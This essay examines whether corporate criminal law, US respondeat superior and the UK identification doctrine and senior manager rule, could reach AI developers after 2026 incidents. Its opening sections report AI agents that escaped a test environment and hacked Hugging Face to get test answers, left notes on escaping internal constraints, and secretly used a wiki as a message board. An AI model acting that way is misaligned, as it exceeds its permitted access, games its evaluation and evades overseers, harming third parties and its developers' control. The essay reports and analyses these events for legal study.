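# Corporate criminal enforcement and monitorships as a way to govern AI developers after serious harms

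## Corporate crime and the AI incidents that raised the question

Corporate criminal enforcement is the use of criminal law against a company itself, rather than the people who run it or work for it. In the United States and the United Kingdom, a company is a legal person, so it can own property, sign contracts, sue and be prosecuted. Prosecutors have brought criminal cases against banks, drug makers, car makers and an aircraft manufacturer, and many of the largest cases ended in a settlement instead of a trial. The settlement often required the company to change how it worked, and sometimes an outsider, called a monitor, checked whether it did.

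In 2026, two events raised the question of whether prosecutors could use the same process against an AI developer, a company that trains advanced AI models. In April, Florida's attorney general opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, over a mass shooting. In July, OpenAI models broke into another company's computers while being tested. As of early December 2026, no criminal charges against OpenAI over either event were publicly known, and Florida was not publicly known to have closed its investigation.

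### What it means to charge a company

Most crimes require both a forbidden act and a mental element, called mens rea. For theft, the act is taking someone else's property, and the mental element is dishonestly intending to keep it. Someone who takes the wrong suitcase by mistake has done the act but has not committed theft, because they were not dishonest.

Mens rea, the mental element of an offence, comes in degrees. People act intentionally when they aim at the result, knowingly when they are practically certain it will follow, and recklessly when they see a serious risk and take it anyway. Some offences require only negligence, the failure to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, and a few require no mental element. The degree matters a great deal when the harm was an accident. A company whose engineers saw a danger and continued may be guilty of an offence that a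 company that caused the same harm with no warning did not commit.

A company can act and form intentions only through people, so a court needs a rule about whose acts and intentions count as the company's. Suppose a regional sales manager bribes an official to win a contract, against written orders from head office. The company is guilty of bribery if the rule covers any employee, but not if it covers only the company's most senior people. US federal courts roughly follow the first rule. English common law followed the second, which Parliament has since widened.

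An AI model makes attribution harder. It is not a legal person in either country, so nobody can charge it, and it is not an employee whose guilt could pass to the employer. A prosecutor therefore has to look for the crime in how people trained and tested the model, what they knew about its behaviour, and which warnings they ignored.

The state normally brings a criminal case, and it must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Anyone with a legal grievance, including a government, can bring a civil suit, and they generally win by showing that their version is more likely than not to be true. The usual result is money or an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. An agency imposes regulatory fines, or asks a court to, when a company breaks rules that the agency administers, and the agency often doesn't have to show that anyone meant to break them.

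Only the criminal case can end in a conviction. A court cannot imprison a company, so it fines it, may order it to compensate victims, and in the United States can put it on probation. The indirect effects can be worse than the fine, since a conviction may cost a company its government contracts or the licences it needs to operate. Both sides therefore have reasons to avoid a trial, and there are three common ways of doing so:

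- In a guilty plea, the company admits the offence in court, and the court convicts and sentences it without a trial.
- In a deferred prosecution agreement (DPA), the prosecutor files charges and then suspends them, and drops them if the company meets set terms for a set period.
- A non-prosecution agreement (NPA) works in a similar way, except that the prosecutor files no charge.

Any of these can come with a monitor, an independent outsider paid by the company who checks its compliance with the settlement or sentence and reports to the authorities.

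### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for the public to download, disclosed that an AI agent (a model that carries out long series of actions with little human direction) had broken into its systems. On 21 July OpenAI announced that the agent was its own. Arnold and Llerena (2026) report in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that OpenAI's researchers were measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. The researchers had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking and placed the models in a test environment without internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to obtain the answers to the test. As far as the public record shows, no human instructed them to do it.

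Fortune (2026) reported Hugging Face's first estimate of "tens of thousands" of automated actions. The company later counted more than 17,000 in a technical report, a figure that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen other state attorneys general cited in a 3 August letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They wrote that the intrusion lasted several days and that the agent also got into four other online services with logins it had found. OpenAI was unaware of this at the time. Hugging Face detected the break-in and reported it to the FBI, and OpenAI worked out only afterwards that its own models were responsible.

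OpenAI has since accepted the main facts. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* acknowledges that the models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and that a highly capable internal-only model did most of this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the intrusion as the most severe case of its kind that the company has found. OpenAI at first treated the intrusion mainly as a security problem but now attributes it to misalignment, saying that the models resorted to methods their developers did not want in order to solve hard tasks.

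What people at OpenAI knew beforehand matters more to a prosecutor than the number of actions. The attorneys general listed several warnings. An agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints. Monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests, and employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from simultaneous evaluations. These claims came from press reports, some citing unnamed sources, and the attorneys general were writing as possible opponents in court, so the claims are leads for an investigator, not findings. The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* adds that OpenAI teams observed misaligned agent activity in late May, about seven weeks before Hugging Face went public, and failed to raise the alarm. This is potentially the most damaging detail, although seeing agents misbehave falls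 well short of knowing that they might attack another company.

Arnold and Llerena describe limited monetary loss and no physical injury, and they doubt that OpenAI had a legal duty to report the incident. California, New York and Illinois each require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which their laws define identically. Three of the four categories require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, and only if the episode demonstrates a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena find it uncertain whether the incident meets each of these conditions, especially the last. Even when the duty applies, the report need contain little more than a date and a short summary. Much of what the public knows is therefore what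 the companies chose to publish, which helps explain why so many officials have turned to subpoenas, legal orders to hand over documents or testify.

Other developers soon disclosed incidents too. According to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), Anthropic announced that its models had hacked into three organisations during testing. Meta blamed a "misconfiguration" for a test in which one of its models reached the internet and hacked another company, and Google made a similar disclosure.

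More incidents at OpenAI also came to light in September. On 7 September, Nolan reported that the company's agents had been using a German wiki as a message board and that OpenAI had kept quiet about it for weeks (*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, 2026). Nine days later, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). By 26 September, it had sent notices to more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot (*OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*, 2026).

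A notice did not necessarily mean a break-in. According to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, the company sent one if a model had bypassed someone's security controls, might have made an online service less available, or had otherwise negatively affected a third party's website. Some cases were still serious. Duball mentions unauthorised access to government websites in Australia and the United States.

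### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six others at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Police arrested Phoenix Ikner, and investigators allege that he used ChatGPT as a sounding board while planning the attack and that the chatbot gave him advice. On 21 April 2026, after prosecutors had initially reviewed the chat logs, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation of OpenAI.

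The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the legal theory that, under Florida law, a person who aids, abets or counsels a crime that someone then commits or attempts may be as guilty as the perpetrator. Uthmeier said that "if ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder". ChatGPT is not a person and OpenAI is a person only in the legal sense, so prosecutors who want to charge the company will need to know about the people inside it.

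Prosecutors subpoenaed OpenAI for organisation charts showing its executives and senior managers on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting, and for a list of everyone working on ChatGPT with their roles. They also demanded the company's policies and training materials, from March 2024 to April 2026, on users who threaten to harm themselves or others and on reporting possible crimes to the police, with the date of every change. Prosecutors could use these records to try to establish who had decided what OpenAI would do when a user talked about violence.

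OpenAI denies responsibility. *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI* (Schneider, 2026) quotes its spokeswoman, Kate Waters, who called the shooting a tragedy. She said that ChatGPT had given factual answers of a kind widely available in public sources and had not encouraged anything illegal or harmful. She also said that the company had volunteered information to law enforcement and was still cooperating. OpenAI's lawyers made much the same argument when they asked a federal court to dismiss three civil suits over the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that they argued a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information. They also argued that ChatGPT is not a product, which matters for product liability but much less for a charge of aiding and abetting.

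When Florida opened its investigation, Ikner faced two counts of first-degree murder and several of attempted first-degree murder, and prosecutors intended to seek the death penalty. He is presumed innocent unless convicted.

In September Uthmeier went further and promised to push for new laws with criminal penalties for technology companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). He may doubt that existing law reaches OpenAI, which is an open question, or he may simply have wanted tougher penalties. He was also running for election that November.

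### Who is investigating

Florida's investigation of the shooting is the only one of the known inquiries that officials have openly described as criminal. The others are civil, congressional or of a kind not yet clear:

- Florida is also suing OpenAI and Altman in a civil case, which Tom's Hardware (2026) distinguishes from the earlier criminal inquiry. Uthmeier filed it on 1 June, as Rohrer (2026), in *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, reports. In late September he asked the judge for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models until it had more safety measures in place, according to Kveglis (2026), in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*.
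- A coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June over its advertising, its data practices and its treatment of minors, among other things. Tom's Hardware judged this to be a step in gathering information and not an accusation. It came before the Hugging Face intrusion.
- Alabama subpoenaed the company on 24 August over Hugging Face. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) is asking whether OpenAI broke the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer-protection laws, which makes this a civil inquiry.
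- California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and followed it with a subpoena about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose, as Duball reports.
- Delaware's Department of Justice had served a subpoena by 2 November, a year after it approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company, according to Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*.
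- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, was reportedly stepping up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers at the end of September. The FTC has civil powers only and must refer suspected crimes to the Justice Department.
- In the Senate, Josh Hawley of Missouri has begun an investigation. Congress can demand evidence and change the law, but it cannot charge anyone.

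California and Delaware both used investigative subpoenas. These can serve a civil or a criminal inquiry, so the name alone does not mean that either state's investigation is criminal.

The fifteen attorneys general who wrote to Altman in August were similarly cautious about the criminal law. They told OpenAI that it might have violated state and federal law, but the statutes they singled out concerned consumer protection and data privacy. They also demanded that the company preserve its records of the intrusion and earlier incidents, protect whistleblowers, and stop the kind of hacking evaluation that had gone wrong until it could show that it could control such tests.

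The FBI had announced no investigation by 24 September, ABC News reported. Its director, Kash Patel, told a congressional hearing that month that the bureau should spend its resources on people who create rogue models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". Under that approach, the FBI would almost certainly not investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, since there is no evidence that OpenAI built its models to attack anyone. But Patel was describing the FBI's priorities, and criminal law is broader than that because recklessness is enough for some offences. Todd Blanche, the US attorney general, left more room for an investigation. He said the Justice Department had no plans to regulate AI, but "if anyone associated with AI violates criminal law, we'll investigate that".

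Some legal experts told the Associated Press that any criminal investigation of the hacks would face an extremely high burden, because the models acted autonomously and nobody appears to have designed them to break into other networks. Jack Nelson, a security chief and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, put more weight on what the developers could foresee. With some hesitation, he compared them to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not wanting the tiger to hurt anyone but knowing that it could.

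## Respondeat superior: liability for what employees do

To charge an AI developer in a US federal court, a prosecutor would normally begin by looking for an employee who had committed a crime. The federal rule, respondeat superior (Latin for "let the master answer"), makes the company guilty too if three things are true:

- An employee or agent committed the offence, including its mental element.
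- They did it within the scope of the job, meaning the kind of work the company gave them, even if they did that work in a forbidden way.
- They intended at least partly to benefit the company.

The employee can be a junior engineer or the chief executive. Courts also read the last element, intent to benefit the company, generously. *Algorithms Acting Badly* (Mihailis Diamantis, 2021) lists cases in which the benefit was a secondary motive, was only hypothetical or never arrived. An engineer who falsifies a safety test to win a promotion, and also to get a product out on time, could satisfy this element even if the launch failed, but one who steals from customers and keeps the money would not.

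The rule began in civil law, where English courts were making employers pay for their workers' wrongs by the end of the seventeenth century. The US Supreme Court accepted it in criminal law in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). Railroad managers had given a sugar company rebates on the railroad's published freight rates, which a federal statute prohibited. The railroad argued that a fine would punish innocent shareholders. The Court upheld the conviction and saw every reason in public policy to punish a company "because of the knowledge and intent of its agents". That statute expressly made railroads liable for their agents' acts, but federal courts later applied the same rule under criminal statutes that did not mention it.

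*United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972) extended the rule. Businesses in Portland, Oregon, formed an association to attract conventions, and the hotels agreed to favour suppliers who contributed to it. Managers at the Portland Hilton twice told their purchasing agent not to take part. The agent threatened a supplier anyway, and later blamed personal anger at the supplier's representative. A federal appeals court upheld Hilton's antitrust conviction because an employee can act within the scope of the job while disobeying orders. An AI developer that had banned a dangerous kind of test in writing could likewise be convicted if an engineer committed a crime by running the test to meet a deadline.

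### Why good safeguards are no defence

A company's precautions are not one of the three elements, so they cannot defeat the charge. As Diamantis explains, a company can be guilty even if it had a reasonable compliance programme and the employee deliberately got round it. Prosecutors still consider the programme when they decide whether to bring charges, and the federal sentencing guidelines can reduce the fine if the programme was effective.

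Supporters of this strictness argue that companies are in the best position to prevent their employees' crimes, because they can train people, watch them, change their incentives and fire them. These measures cost money, but a company that must pay whenever an employee breaks the law has a reason to keep spending on prevention as long as each dollar saves more than a dollar in expected penalties. Courts therefore don't have to work out how much the company should spend.

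Most scholars, including Diamantis, nevertheless think the rule is too broad. It punishes companies that did everything they reasonably could, and may frighten others into wasteful compliance work. Some critics fear the opposite, that a company may put less effort into compliance if it expects to be liable whatever it does.

### Adding up what employees know

The rule is also too narrow when a large company divides a job among so many people that none of them knows enough to be guilty. The doctrine of collective knowledge partly solves this problem by letting a court add together what different employees know.

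The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). The bank had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000, but it failed to report a customer who repeatedly withdrew more than that by presenting several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000. The appeals court approved an instruction telling jurors that if three employees each knew a different part of the reporting requirement, "the bank knows them all". Few courts outside the First Circuit, which covers part of New England, have adopted this doctrine of combining employees' knowledge, and Diamantis notes that courts consider themselves free to reject it.

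Suppose three people at an AI developer are preparing a test of a model's hacking ability. One has seen the model escape from a restricted environment. Another knows that the new test environment has an unguarded route to the internet. The third knows that the model will run with its safety filters off. They have not told each other what they know, and each fact looks manageable by itself. Together, the facts mean that a model with no filters may be able to attack other people's computers.

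If a court adds up the employees' knowledge, the company knew all three facts. This could prove the knowledge element of an offence such as knowingly failing to report a hazard, and it stops the company from pleading ignorance just because it had split up the work. But the prosecutor may still fail to prove knowledge, because nobody put the facts together and concluded that the test endangered outsiders. A defence lawyer would argue that the company did not conclude it either.

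Intent is even harder to establish by combining employees' states of mind, because it concerns what someone was trying to do. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, requires intentional access. If three people each wanted to run a safe test, their intentions do not combine into an intent to break into someone else's computer. Recklessness fits better, but none of the three saw the whole risk. In *Bank of New England*, the prosecution also had to prove that the bank broke the law wilfully. Its employees' combined knowledge was not enough to prove this, and the court relied on evidence that the bank had been flagrantly indifferent to its reporting duties.

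### When software acts and no employee is guilty

Respondeat superior works well when people use software to carry out a crime they have planned. Diamantis describes a case in which poster sellers on Amazon's marketplace agreed not to compete on price. One programmed its software to price just below the cheapest outside competitor, and the other programmed its software to match the first seller's price. Although the software then set the prices, the Justice Department could easily bring charges because people had agreed on the scheme and built the software to carry it out.

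Respondeat superior is hard to apply when software causes harm that nobody planned. The programmers may work for a different company from the one using the software. The harm may come from an unexpected interaction between one company's program, another's way of using it and a third's hardware. Large teams build advanced systems, so each person's contribution may be necessary for the harm but not enough to cause it alone. Machine learning adds to the difficulty because developers do not write the rules the system follows, and the system can misbehave even when everyone involved has acted properly. In that case, no employee has committed a crime that a court could attribute to the company.

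A prosecutor also cannot charge the software instead. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) observe in *Operational Agency* that software can carry out the physical part of a crime, such as getting into a protected computer, but not the mental part.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber. In an interview with Corporate Crime Reporter, *Mihailis Diamantis on the Disappearing Victims of Corporate Crime*, Diamantis says the prosecutor reportedly could not find an individual Uber employee with the mental state required for manslaughter. The federal rule did not govern this state case, but a federal case would also fail if prosecutors could not find a guilty employee. Prosecutors later charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. Mukherjee and Chang warn that blame can fall on the nearest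 human, regardless of how much control that person had.

Diamantis thinks the gap will grow. He predicted on Oxford Law Blogs (2019) that algorithms would replace employees as the leading cause of corporate harm, and he argues that companies now have a reason to automate even when it would not otherwise be profitable. How much this affects their decisions is unclear. He told Corporate Crime Reporter that he knew of no company memo proposing to replace employees with algorithms to avoid prosecution, though he sees companies using algorithms to avoid liability.

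The gap is also narrower because somebody usually decides to switch the system on, and that decision may be an offence if they knew the system was dangerous. Diamantis makes a similar point about Wanda Holbrook, whom a robot killed at a Michigan car-parts factory in 2015. If no company had been able to monitor, update or shut down the robot, her husband might have sued the factory's owner over the employee who authorised its use without those safeguards. A prosecutor would need to prove more than the husband would in that civil claim, but the same reasoning applies to an engineer who runs a model despite clear warnings.

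### Treating an algorithm as an employee

Diamantis begins his repair with the act. He argues that a company can do things through its algorithms, as a person does things with their hands, without the law having to recognise the algorithms as people. The question is then which algorithms belong to which company.

In *Employed Algorithms*, Diamantis (2022) argues that a company employs an algorithm if it substantially controls the algorithm and substantially benefits from it. He had already derived these two tests from respondeat superior in *Algorithms Acting Badly*. He reads scope of employment as a rough proxy for the company's control over a worker, and intent to benefit as a rough proxy for what the company gains from the work.

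Control means the power to prevent the harm. A court would ask whether the company could design the algorithm, modify it, override its decisions or shut it down. No single power is decisive, but the more of them a company has, the stronger the case that it had control. Indirect power also counts, such as the ability to make a supplier act through a contract or economic pressure. If several companies control the same algorithm, a court could attribute the harm to more than one of them. A developer testing its own model on its own computers would normally have all four powers.

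The benefit test is about fairness, because shareholders and others who gain when an algorithm performs well should also bear the cost when it hurts someone. Diamantis requires both tests because either alone would catch too many companies. A social media company controls its platform, but he thinks it would be wrong to hold the company automatically responsible whenever a user sends abuse or steals an identity. The benefit test alone could blame people who do not control the algorithm. He cites estimates that Google makes between about $10 and $359 from each user, while the average user values internet search at $17,500. Users therefore get most of the benefit, but it would be absurd to blame them for harm that Google's algorithm causes.

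These examples leave unclear whether a company must benefit from the harmful act itself or only from the activity in general. In the social media example, Diamantis says that the benefit test is not met if the company does not profit from the illegal use. In the Uber example, he says that it is met because the company benefited from the car's productive activity in general, although it gained nothing from the collision. The results probably differ because a user chose to misuse the platform, whereas nobody misused the car. But a court would have to choose between the two readings, and an AI developer whose model attacked another company during a test would have a much better defence under the first.

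### Inferring what the company intended

Once the act is attributed to the company, prosecutors must still prove the mental element. In *Corporate Criminal Minds* (2016), Diamantis proposes that jurors consider the company as a whole instead of examining each employee's state of mind. They would infer the mental state that most likely accompanied the act from the circumstances and the company's other acts, as they already do with human defendants. He told Corporate Crime Reporter, in *Columbia Law School Associate Mihailis Diamantis on Corporate Criminal Minds*, that this would also spare courts from assessing every employee involved.

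Diamantis (2020), in *The Extended Corporate Mind*, applies the idea to automated decisions. He borrows a philosophical theory that a person's mind can include outside aids to thought, such as a calculator or a card index of contacts. By analogy, he argues, courts should sometimes treat a company as if it knows the information on its servers and intends the decisions of its automated systems. He would infer a guilty mental state from patterns of harmful conduct, whether people or algorithms produced it.

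A bank's lending software might keep rejecting qualified applicants from one ethnic group. After the first month, the most likely explanation may be a mistake. But if the bank has the rejection figures, receives complaints and leaves the software running for two years, a jury could reasonably infer that the bank knew about the discrimination and accepted it, even without evidence that a manager had said so.

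### Objections

A pattern of conduct takes time to appear, and the public may demand a prosecution after the first disaster. *Corporate Criminal Minds* partly addresses this by letting jurors consider the surrounding circumstances as well as repeated conduct, as they do when someone is on trial for a single killing. For an AI developer, the circumstances might include earlier test results, outside complaints and how long it took to fix known faults. This is sensible, but much of the evidence would again be about what employees knew and did. If nothing had gone wrong before and nobody had seen a warning, jurors would have little basis for inferring fault, and the company should probably be acquitted.

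Software also makes it harder to say what counts as a pattern. Repetition within a single run, as in the Hugging Face intrusion, is good evidence of how the model behaves but not of what its developer intended.

Other critics doubt that an AI model has a mental state that a court could attribute to the company. Brady, in *Beyond Respondeat Superior*, objects that AI does not intend to benefit a company in the human sense, so calling it a rogue employee stretches the doctrine too far. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, think that AI systems pursue goals but argue that those goals do not reliably belong to one model or one running copy of it. A group of agents may share a goal, compete, or do both. What looks like a single agent may also combine models from several companies, so a court might struggle to establish whose software caused the harm.

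Diamantis agrees that algorithms have no minds and never intend to benefit anyone, so he replaces the employee's intent with the tests of control and benefit, and looks for the mental state in the company. This reply works for *Algorithms Acting Badly*, and it is very close to Brady's own suggestion that AI is a structural extension of the company. It works less well for *The Extended Corporate Mind*, where a system's decision can count as the company's intention. If a model breaks into a computer that its developers told it to leave alone, it seems wrong to say that the company intended the break-in merely because the model chose it.

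Mukherjee and Chang would use the model's behaviour more cautiously, treating its pursuit of goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safety features as evidence of the choices people made when they built and deployed it. The guilt would remain with people and companies. This approach fits existing criminal law better, but it would not help if nobody had made a blameworthy choice.

The objection about precautions is the most serious for a developer. If a court treats a model like an employee, and safeguards are no defence to an employee's crime, a developer that tested carefully and was unlucky could still be guilty. Diamantis replies that his two tests establish only that the company acted, and that a prosecutor must still prove fault. He would prefer courts to judge fault by a better method than respondeat superior, such as asking what an average company would have had in mind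 in the same circumstances, or whether the company's culture encouraged the offence. He concedes that his proposal could inherit some of respondeat superior's defects if courts kept using it to establish mental states. *Employed Algorithms* seems more vulnerable to the objection, since it would make the company liable as if the algorithm were a human employee.

Diamantis later proposed a way to measure carelessness in *Reasonable AI* (2025). An algorithm would be negligent if it caused injuries at a higher rate, for example per mile driven, than the combined average for all humans and AI systems doing the same thing. The standard would rise as the technology improved. But the test measures results, so a developer would get no credit for precautions that failed to lower the rate. It also needs plenty of comparable activity, which exists for driving but barely exists for testing whether an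 unreleased model can hack. Even a good measure of negligence would not prove a crime that requires knowledge or intent.

### What a workable rule would need

*Vicarious Liability for AI* (Diamantis, 2023) sets out criteria for any rule that holds one party liable for harm an algorithm causes. The rule should produce good outcomes, including efficient incentives for developers and users and just treatment of victims. It should also have a realistic chance of adoption and promote values that matter in programming, such as explainability, the ability to explain why a system did what it did. Diamantis finds that most existing proposals fail these criteria.

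Judges created respondeat superior and extended it to companies, so in principle they could adopt his tests and extend it to algorithms without waiting for Congress. The tests also avoid making a company liable for every accident, which he thinks would discourage useful innovation and weaken the moral authority of criminal law. He adds that even under strict liability, courts would still have to decide which company an algorithm belonged to.

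The test's weak point is predictability. Diamantis admits that companies could not always know in advance whether their control and benefit were "substantial", and that lawyers would spend a great deal of time and money arguing over it. He still prefers this test to a fixed list of powers or a dollar threshold, because companies would divide up control and profits to fall just outside any fixed rule. Neither approach would cover an algorithm that no company controlled or benefited from, a problem he leaves for the future.

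## The identification doctrine and the UK senior manager rule

Unlike US federal courts, English courts never made companies liable for every employee's crimes. They hold an employer liable for an ordinary employee's act mainly when the offence requires no mental element, as the Crown Prosecution Service's *Corporate Prosecutions* explains. For other offences they developed the identification doctrine, under which a company is guilty only if its "directing mind and will" committed the offence. In a large company only a handful of people qualified, and after 2018 even the chief executive did not always qualify. Parliament has since added a wider rule covering senior managers, at first for economic crimes only and, from 29 June 2026, for every offence.

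### The search for a directing mind

The phrase comes from a civil case about a shipwreck, *Lennard's Carrying Co v Asiatic Petroleum* (1915). Poor maintenance caused a ship's engines to fail, the ship ran aground, and the cargo's owners sued. As Lincoln's Inn (2018) describes, the dispute was over whether the loss occurred without the "actual fault or privity" of the company that owned the ship. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, had to decide whose fault counted as the company's own. Medcroft and Sagan (2023) quote Viscount Haldane's answer that it was the fault of the person who is "the very ego and centre of the personality of the corporation". The director who managed the ship fitted that description and could not show he was free of fault, so the company lost.

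Criminal courts borrowed the idea. The leading case is *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass*, decided in 1971 but usually dated to 1972, when it was reported. A pensioner in Northwich tried to buy washing powder advertised in the shop window at a shilling off. The reduced packets had run out, and an assistant had filled the shelf with full-price ones the evening before without telling the store manager. The manager had recorded that all special offers were in order without checking the washing powder. The pensioner paid full price and complained, and Tesco was charged with giving a misleading price.

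The statute gave Tesco a defence if the offence was the fault of "another person" and the company itself had taken all reasonable precautions. Tesco, which had hundreds of stores, blamed the manager. A branch inspector, an area controller and a regional director ranked between him and the board. The House of Lords held that he was "another person" and quashed the conviction.

The judges did not quite agree on who would have counted as the company. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, compares their tests in its *Corporate Criminal Liability Options Paper* (2022). Lord Reid included the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers, plus anyone to whom the board had given full discretion to act independently. Viscount Dilhorne looked for someone in actual control who did not answer to anyone else in the company for how they used that control.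 Hansard (1971) records that within six weeks of the judgment an MP complained that nobody had expected a large concern to escape "simply by blaming one of its managers", but the minister saw no need to change the law.

*Meridian Global Funds v Securities Commission* (1995), a civil appeal from New Zealand to the Privy Council in London, took a more flexible approach. A fund manager's chief investment officer had bought shares without the directors' knowledge, and the company had not given the notice the law required. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that a court should use the purpose of the particular statute to decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. The investment officer's knowledge was enough, since otherwise a company could avoid the duty to give notice by not informing its board.

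English criminal courts mostly kept *Meridian* to narrow statutes. If they had applied it widely, Parliament might not have needed to change the law. In *R v St Regis Paper* (2011), a paper company's technical manager had made false entries in its pollution records. According to the judgment, published by the National Archives, the trial judge thought the manager's state of mind was the company's because it had entrusted him with its waste disposal. The Court of Appeal disagreed. It found no basis for making the company liable through the intentions of someone who was not its directing mind, according to *R v St Regis Paper Co Ltd* (2011), a summary by LCCSA, a solicitors' association. An AI developer would probably not have been liable either if one of its managers had falsified the records of a safety test.

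### The Barclays case

During the 2008 banking crisis Barclays needed new capital quickly to avoid a government rescue, and it turned to investors in Qatar, among others. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO), which prosecutes complex fraud and bribery, alleged that the Qatari investors insisted on a larger commission than the bank was publicly offering. In the first of two fundraisings, they wanted 3.25 per cent rather than the published 1.5 per cent. The SFO alleged that Barclays hid the difference in a £42 million advisory contract, and later signed another for £280 million. It charged the bank and four senior executives, including the chief executive, but did not pursue the finance director because of ill health. The four denied dishonesty and were acquitted.

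The courts assumed that the allegations were true and considered whether the bank could be guilty. A Crown Court judge dismissed the charges against it in May 2018, and Lord Justice Davis (2018), in *The Serious Fraud Office v Barclays Plc & Anor*, refused to reinstate them. The courts reasoned, according to the Law Commission, that the executives could negotiate with investors, but the board and its finance committee had kept the power to approve the fundraisings, and their approval was not a formality. The executives therefore lacked "entire autonomy to do the deal in question". On the SFO's account, they had deceived the other decision-makers, which would have been unnecessary if the decision had been theirs.

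This follows from *Tesco*, but it surprised many lawyers. The House of Lords had used "full discretion" to include people below the board among a company's directing minds. In *Barclays* the court used it to exclude two directors who most people assumed were directing minds already. The outcome also gave boards a poor incentive, since a company was safer from prosecution if its directors knew little about what its executives were doing.

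### Why small firms were easier to convict

Suppose a law requires AI developers to file the results of their safety tests and makes it an offence to knowingly file a false one. At a start-up with four employees, the founder runs the test, changes the result and files it. She is the only director and answers to nobody, so under the identification doctrine the company is guilty. At a developer with 5,000 employees, the head of testing does the same thing, but she reports to the board only through the chief technology officer and the chief executive. This company is not guilty, although its models may be far more dangerous. Even if the chief executive had filed the false result, the company could still have argued that the board had reserved the decision for itself.

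Courts sometimes avoided this result. In *Tesco v Brent* (1993), the High Court treated the knowledge of an employee who sold an age-restricted video as the company's knowledge. It reasoned that Parliament cannot have wanted to punish a shopkeeper who worked alone but let a big chain go free. That reasoning applied only to the video offence, and most crimes stayed under the general rule.

In *Barclays*, Davis thought the complaint about large companies had some merit. He replied that they have to delegate, because the board of an international business cannot follow every transaction, and that it would be wrong to presume they delegate to escape prosecution. He is probably right about their motives, but delegation still leaves the large developer not guilty where the start-up is guilty.

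### What section 250 provides

Parliament first applied the senior manager rule to economic crimes such as fraud, bribery and money laundering. Under section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, in force from 26 December that year, a company was guilty of such an offence if a senior manager committed it. The Crime and Policing Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). Its section 250 replaced section 196 for conduct from 29 June 2026 onwards, so prosecutors will still need the older rules for earlier conduct.

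Under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, an organisation commits any UK offence that its senior manager commits while acting within the "actual or apparent scope of their authority". The section covers companies and partnerships of every size, including foreign ones. The identification doctrine remains a separate route to corporate liability, though prosecutors will seldom need it.

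A senior manager is anyone with a significant role in deciding how "the whole or a substantial part" of the organisation's activities should be run, or in actually running them. According to the UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025), job title, pay and employment status do not determine who qualifies. Under the notes, the term covers people in strategic compliance roles and those with significant roles in human resources, and whether a part is "substantial" depends on its importance to the business as a whole. The manager needs only a significant role in the decision, not final authority over it, which removes much of the difficulty in *Barclays*.

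The authority requirement is met if the act was of a kind the manager was allowed to do, or that someone in that post would ordinarily do. The company need not have authorised a crime. The notes give the example of a chief financial officer who lies about the company's finances, since making statements about the finances is part of the job. Cases will be harder when a company has told outsiders exactly what a manager may not do. SMB's *Taxi for "directing mind and will"! A suitable vehicle has arrived* expresses doubt that "apparent authority" will always help the prosecution in such cases. The Law Commission had suggested a simpler test of whether the senior manager engaged in, authorised or permitted the conduct.

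Under an exception to the senior manager rule, a company is not guilty if all of the conduct took place outside the UK and the company would not have committed the offence by doing the same thing itself. Some UK offences apply to British citizens anywhere in the world. If a British research director at a Californian company commits one in California, the exception keeps the company from being guilty merely because of the director's nationality. The exception would not help if the director had deliberately hacked a computer in London from California, because the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the main UK hacking statute, covers attacks from abroad on computers in the UK.

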